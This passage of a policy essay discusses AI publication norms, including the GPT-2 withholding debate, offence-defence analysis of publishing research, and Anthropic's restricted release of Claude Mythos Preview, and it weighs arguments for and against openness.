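Authors disagreed about what the conference's broader impact statements should cover. The Partnership on AI, citing Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues' *Institutionalizing Ethics in AI Through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), traces part of the confusion to the term "broader impacts", which the US National Science Foundation uses for the benefits that grant applicants promise. Some authors likewise wrote about benefits, others discussed only harms, and a third group included matters such as research ethics. Reviewers would have had trouble judging such different statements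 by one standard.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also worried that the statements would become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research. If researchers first consider consequences when they write up their results, it is too late to design the project around any problems they find. The institute wanted researchers to consider consequences before starting a project, and senior researchers to teach newcomers to do the same.

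In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. It included a question about "negative societal impacts", which removed much of the ambiguity. The Partnership welcomed the extra structure for authors and reviewers. However, an author can complete a checklist with less thought than a page of prose requires. NeurIPS still used a checklist in 2026. Another machine learning conference, ICLR, adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting.

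The white paper offers no evidence that either format led researchers to change a project or withhold anything. Its case for impact statements is that researchers who regularly try to foresee consequences should get better at it. That is plausible, but people improve fastest when they find out whether they were right, and the effects of a paper may take years to appear.

### What the norms would cost

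The Partnership applied its own advice to the white paper and listed the ways in which the recommendations could backfire.

| Danger | How it could arise | Remedy the Partnership offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Authors have less time for research, and overstretched reviewers have more to do. | A database of experts who can help with reviews. |
| Box-ticking and resentment | Reviews are slow, decisions go unexplained, and authors meet the letter of the rules without thinking. | A list of mistakes to avoid, and example statements for authors to follow. |
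| False security | Everyone assumes that a reviewed paper is safe, although the review missed something. | Continued reflection as the research develops, in place of a single check. |
| Incentives to hide risks | Authors conceal serious dangers, or companies draw attention to minor ones. | Reviewers do not rely on the authors' list alone. |
| Ideas for attackers | A frank discussion of misuse shows people how to do harm. | Authors submit the discussion for review, and editors redact parts before publication. |
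| Curbs on inquiry | Researchers avoid basic work with no obvious benefit, or reviewers reject harmless papers. | Restrictions only in rare cases, with the trade-off under constant review. |
| Cultural subjectivity | People with different values disagree about what counts as harm, and authors may struggle to explain their views in English. | Discussion at conferences, varied formats at workshops, and human rights law as a common reference. |

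Some of these remedies create more work. The database would need experts from outside AI, and conferences do not usually pay reviewers. An AI researcher may count reviewing as part of the job, but a social scientist or a member of an affected community may have no employer paying for that time. The white paper does not estimate how many hours its recommendations would take, so it is hard to judge whether they are worth the time.

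The Partnership on AI also warns on its project page that small organisations could suffer if elaborate internal reviews became standard. It suggests identifying low-risk work quickly so that most papers can go ahead without delay. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) similarly proposes reducing administrative requirements for low-risk laboratory research, while extending the agency's biosafety rules to all biohazards.

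The new U.S. Government policy on biology gives an idea of what a full review system requires. Within 180 days, every institution that receives federal money for the life sciences must appoint an official contact and set up a review group of at least five qualified people with no conflicts of interest. It must also train its researchers every year. A large university or AI company could do this, but the two Brown students who copied GPT-2 could not have done it on their own.

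## Objections: whether withholding reduces harm, and whom it serves

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suspect that most disputes about publication norms stem from specific beliefs rather than from different views of how much openness is worth. People disagree about how large the risks are, including the risk that restriction leaves AI in the control of a few wealthy groups and countries. They also disagree about whether restriction works, since a rival may build and release the same thing, and about how dangerous future systems will be. Someone who expects much more harmful systems soon has reason to develop norms now, even if current models don't need them.

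Crootof's case relies most on that expectation about the future. OpenAI's critics in 2019 mostly doubted that restriction works or distrusted the company.

### Whether withholding is futile

In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good work but "science-as-usual", a step that any of tens of laboratories might take within a month or two. He argued that withholding one model achieves nothing when the whole field is developing similar ones. Lipton still thought machine-written text could do harm, having trained networks in 2015 to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers.

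A reader replied that OpenAI had only hoped to gain time. Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

Lipton turned out to be only partly right. Several groups could reproduce the model, but nobody published a full-size copy for about six months. Most spammers and fraudsters could not train such a model themselves, so they had to wait until someone published one.

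A delay is useful only if people use the extra time. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), also expected someone to copy the model within months, but thought the pause gave lawmakers a chance to respond. He conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from faking public opinion were also best able to build their own model. Withholding therefore mainly hinders people with less money and skill. Shevlane and Dafoe think hindering them still matters, because researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a model, not just the most capable.

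Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the reasoning behind the futility argument. Suppose ten laboratories have each built the same risky model. Each can truthfully say that another will publish if it holds back, so its own release makes no difference. If all ten reason this way, all ten publish, even if each would have preferred that none did. They therefore want researchers to set aside what other groups are about to publish and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

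That is a good way to choose a norm, but poor advice for a laboratory acting alone. If the other nine publish anyway, the tenth loses credit and users and protects nobody. OpenAI accepted this in November 2019, when it released the full GPT-2 partly because others had already published larger models. Crootof's list omits the question of whether someone else has published the same thing. If someone has, that is a good reason to end a restriction, but a weaker reason never to start one, because every laboratory could give it.

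### Whether openness protects

Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that publishing the model would make people safer. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as chemical weapons and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked video. Zhang argued that society has to restrict the materials and instructions for a nuclear bomb because knowing about the bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do.

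Zhang's example is photo editing. Stalin had photographs altered to remove rivals he had executed, at a time when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Thirty years after Photoshop gave schoolchildren the same ability, society was relatively unharmed, which Zhang attributes to everyone knowing about Photoshop. Zhang expected people to become similarly sceptical of machine-written text. But Zhang allowed that a short delay between a paper and its code might be wise for the most dangerous deceptive technologies, and urged OpenAI to name a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them.

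The argument supports publicizing a model more than releasing its weights. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 led the *Guardian* and *Wired* to cover the model within days, so millions of people could learn that such software existed without being able to run the full version.

Zelikman also doubted the comparison with Photoshop, because pictures usually support a claim that people make in words, whereas text is how they make the claim. The main worry was thousands of short comments that create the appearance of public support, more than a single convincing fake. When someone flooded the US communications regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, the near-identical wording revealed that they were fake. A language model could vary the wording at almost no cost, and readers who know this still cannot tell which commenters are real. Zelikman considered several ways to adapt, including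 verifying every user's identity and trusting only people one knows, and found that each would sacrifice something valuable about the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe add that general suspicion can make people distrust true information too.

The researchers who built the fake-news generator Grover made a more technical case for releasing it. In computer security, defenders study the strongest attack they can construct, a practice called threat modelling. Zellers, one of the researchers, argued that Grover was the best available model of an attacker and also a strong detector, which could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy. Training the largest version cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could build something bigger. Zellers thought that letting researchers probe the model without seeing its weights would either fail to stop misuse or hinder work on defences.

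Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, took a similar view. In September 2019 his team published the full weights of CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model slightly larger than GPT-2. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* likens releasing the model to information security research, where defenders need access to the tools that attackers might use. Before the release, the company reviewed the risks with advice from the Partnership on AI. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Socher had earlier criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. By the time CTRL came out, he accepted that they were, and gave this as a reason for more openness.

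Zellers's argument shows why researchers working on detection need the weights. It does not show that everybody should have them, and Zellers did not claim that it did. Zellers ends the essay by calling for community norms that would discourage people from releasing attacks before there are defences, so one of the best security arguments for openness leads to much the same conclusion as Crootof's.

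### How Shevlane and Dafoe weigh attackers against defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their ideas from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, told them that OpenAI's delay of several months was too long because software researchers often wait only about a month. But a month is roughly enough time to repair a program, not to restore the public's trust in written text.

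They proposed working out the offence-defence balance of knowledge for each case, meaning whether a published finding helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent the misuse. The analysis has three parts:

1. *Counterfactual possession.* Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another? Would defenders? Publication changes little for anyone who would have had the knowledge regardless.
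2. *Capacity to apply it.* Would attackers read and understand the work, and how much money and further expertise would they still need? Could they turn a defensive finding, such as the design of a detector, into a better attack?
3. *Availability and cost of defences.* How many more people would work on a solution after publication? Does an effective one exist? Can someone impose it centrally, or must millions of people change their behaviour?

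Publication therefore most helps people who can use a finding but could not make it themselves. Who these people are depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps skilled groups that were close to finding it themselves, code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train the model. So Shevlane and Dafoe would compare several forms of release instead of asking only whether to publish.

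The table applies their questions to a flaw in a program, a newly described pathogen and software that imitates a voice.

| Question | Software flaw | Pathogen | Voice imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since there is a constant supply of flaws to find. | Less often, since a scientific discovery is usually harder to make. | Some could rebuild a model from a paper, but few could come up with the original idea. |
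| What would they still need? | Very little, if someone publishes working attack code. | A laboratory and the skill to use it. | Very little, if developers publish the trained model. |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, which can take weeks to write and removes the flaw completely. | Sometimes. There is still no vaccine for HIV. | Only partial ones, because people need to recognise each other by voice. |
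| How hard is it to spread? | Easy, through automatic updates. | Hard, since treatments must reach people individually. | Hard. Detectors would have to monitor calls and would flag some real ones. |

The voice example comes from a real fraud, in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, and such habits are much harder to change than code. Shevlane and Dafoe expect much AI misuse to be like this, because AI automates human activities and can therefore take a person's place in conversation, banking or online debate.

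Automatic detection does not solve the problem in general. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the ones that remained were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. The defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could have made the discovery themselves, so publication helps them less than it helps a small-time fraudster.

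For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps defenders less in AI than in computer security, and that it will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, though they do not estimate the fraction. Their evidence is a handful of examples, and a different selection might have favored openness more. They do establish that the success of disclosing software flaws is not enough reason to assume that publishing AI research improves security.

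They focus on deliberate misuse, discuss accidents only in an appendix, and set aside structural risks such as military instability and unemployment. They also do not count the benefits of publication outside security, including economic growth, scientific progress and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. Those benefits could make a paper worth publishing even if it helps attackers on balance.

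### Whether safety is a pretext

VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* (2019) reports that Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anandkumar argued that it would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who had the least access to resources, and do little to stop malicious groups from copying the model. Anandkumar also accused the company of using danger as clickbait.

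The way OpenAI announced the model made that second charge easier to believe. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* (2019) reports that the company briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories all appeared on the same day. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Lipton thought both sides might be partly right, since OpenAI's staff often spoke of their fears about misuse but the company had a history of seeking attention for immature work.

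Crootof accepts that a developer might exaggerate risks to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She replies that openness has many forms. A developer can keep its weights private and still explain what the system does and why it is holding back. Outsiders can then weigh how credible the danger is against the commercial advantage of secrecy, and publicly criticise reasons that "don't pass the laugh test". She also agrees that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones, though she thinks OpenAI reduced this problem by sharing GPT-2 with partners.

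Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures and institutions to govern decisions about withholding research, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Crootof relies more on public criticism, which works only if outsiders can check what the developer tells them. But a company that controls the only copy of a model also controls most of the evidence about it.

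### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that would use it to secure their code.

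Anthropic disclosed much of what Crootof had asked for. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) lists some of the findings, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

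Sceptics still suspected that the announcement was marketing. One was Peter Swire, whose work on when disclosure helps security informs Shevlane and Dafoe's own. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* (2026), he called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many cybersecurity professors thought the model was about what they had expected. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes someone who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement, but he expected the caution to be justified.

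Some outsiders could test the model, including the British government's AI Security Institute, to which Anthropic gave early access. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up in a field already improving quickly. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. However, the institute's simulated networks lacked many of the protections that real ones have.

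The fullest check, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), combined about fifteen tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. Most of those tests measured the ability to exploit flaws, and the evidence on finding them was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to more than three times their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype.

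Crootof's reply therefore held up better for Mythos than it had for GPT-2. Outsiders could tell that the claim about exploiting flaws was well supported and the one about finding them less so. But they relied heavily on Anthropic's own results and on testers and partners the company had chosen. A less forthcoming developer could have made the same announcement and given them much less to examine.

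The restriction also suited the danger unusually well. Shevlane and Dafoe think defenders gain most from a head start when the danger is a software flaw, because the maker can fix the program before attackers learn of the flaw. Scientific American reported that 99% of the flaws found by Mythos were still unpatched more than a week after the announcement.

None of this answers Anandkumar's complaint about who gets access. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as limited to a few major technology companies. That is somewhat too narrow, because the programme also included 40 other organisations, but large firms clearly came first. Anthropic did donate $4 million to open-source security groups, but a small company outside the programme still had to wait for others to fix the software it used and could not search its own code with the same tool.

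Anthropic lifted part of the restriction after nine weeks. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it announced Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because one would expect a short delay whether the company was buying time for repairs or building interest in a product it was about to sell.

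Motive is a poor way to judge restrictions, because open releases can be self-interested too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave competitive reasons for a planned open release in a 2022 email. *Open for Business* (2023) examines how large technology companies have used both open-source software and the word "open" to their advantage. Companies also keep secrets without mentioning safety. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* links Google's growing silence about how its best models work to competition. More useful questions are whether a restriction fits the danger, who gets access while it lasts, and what would end it.

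### Products, paid access and open weights

Crootof wrote about research, and most of the proposals that followed concern papers. Shevlane describes why this focus is awkward. AI researchers share trained models as a by-product of science, which gives the models a kind of "diplomatic immunity", although anyone who downloads one has a working machine. Conference rules cover only papers, so they don't apply to a company that sells access to a model through its own servers or puts the weights online.

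According to The Decoder, most developers after GPT-2 tested their models, added safeguards and then released them, often as a paid service, rather than in stages. Offering a model as a service gives the developer more control than publishing it, since the developer can change the safeguards or cut off a customer after release. Outside researchers get less access than they would with the model's weights, and the developer alone decides how much.
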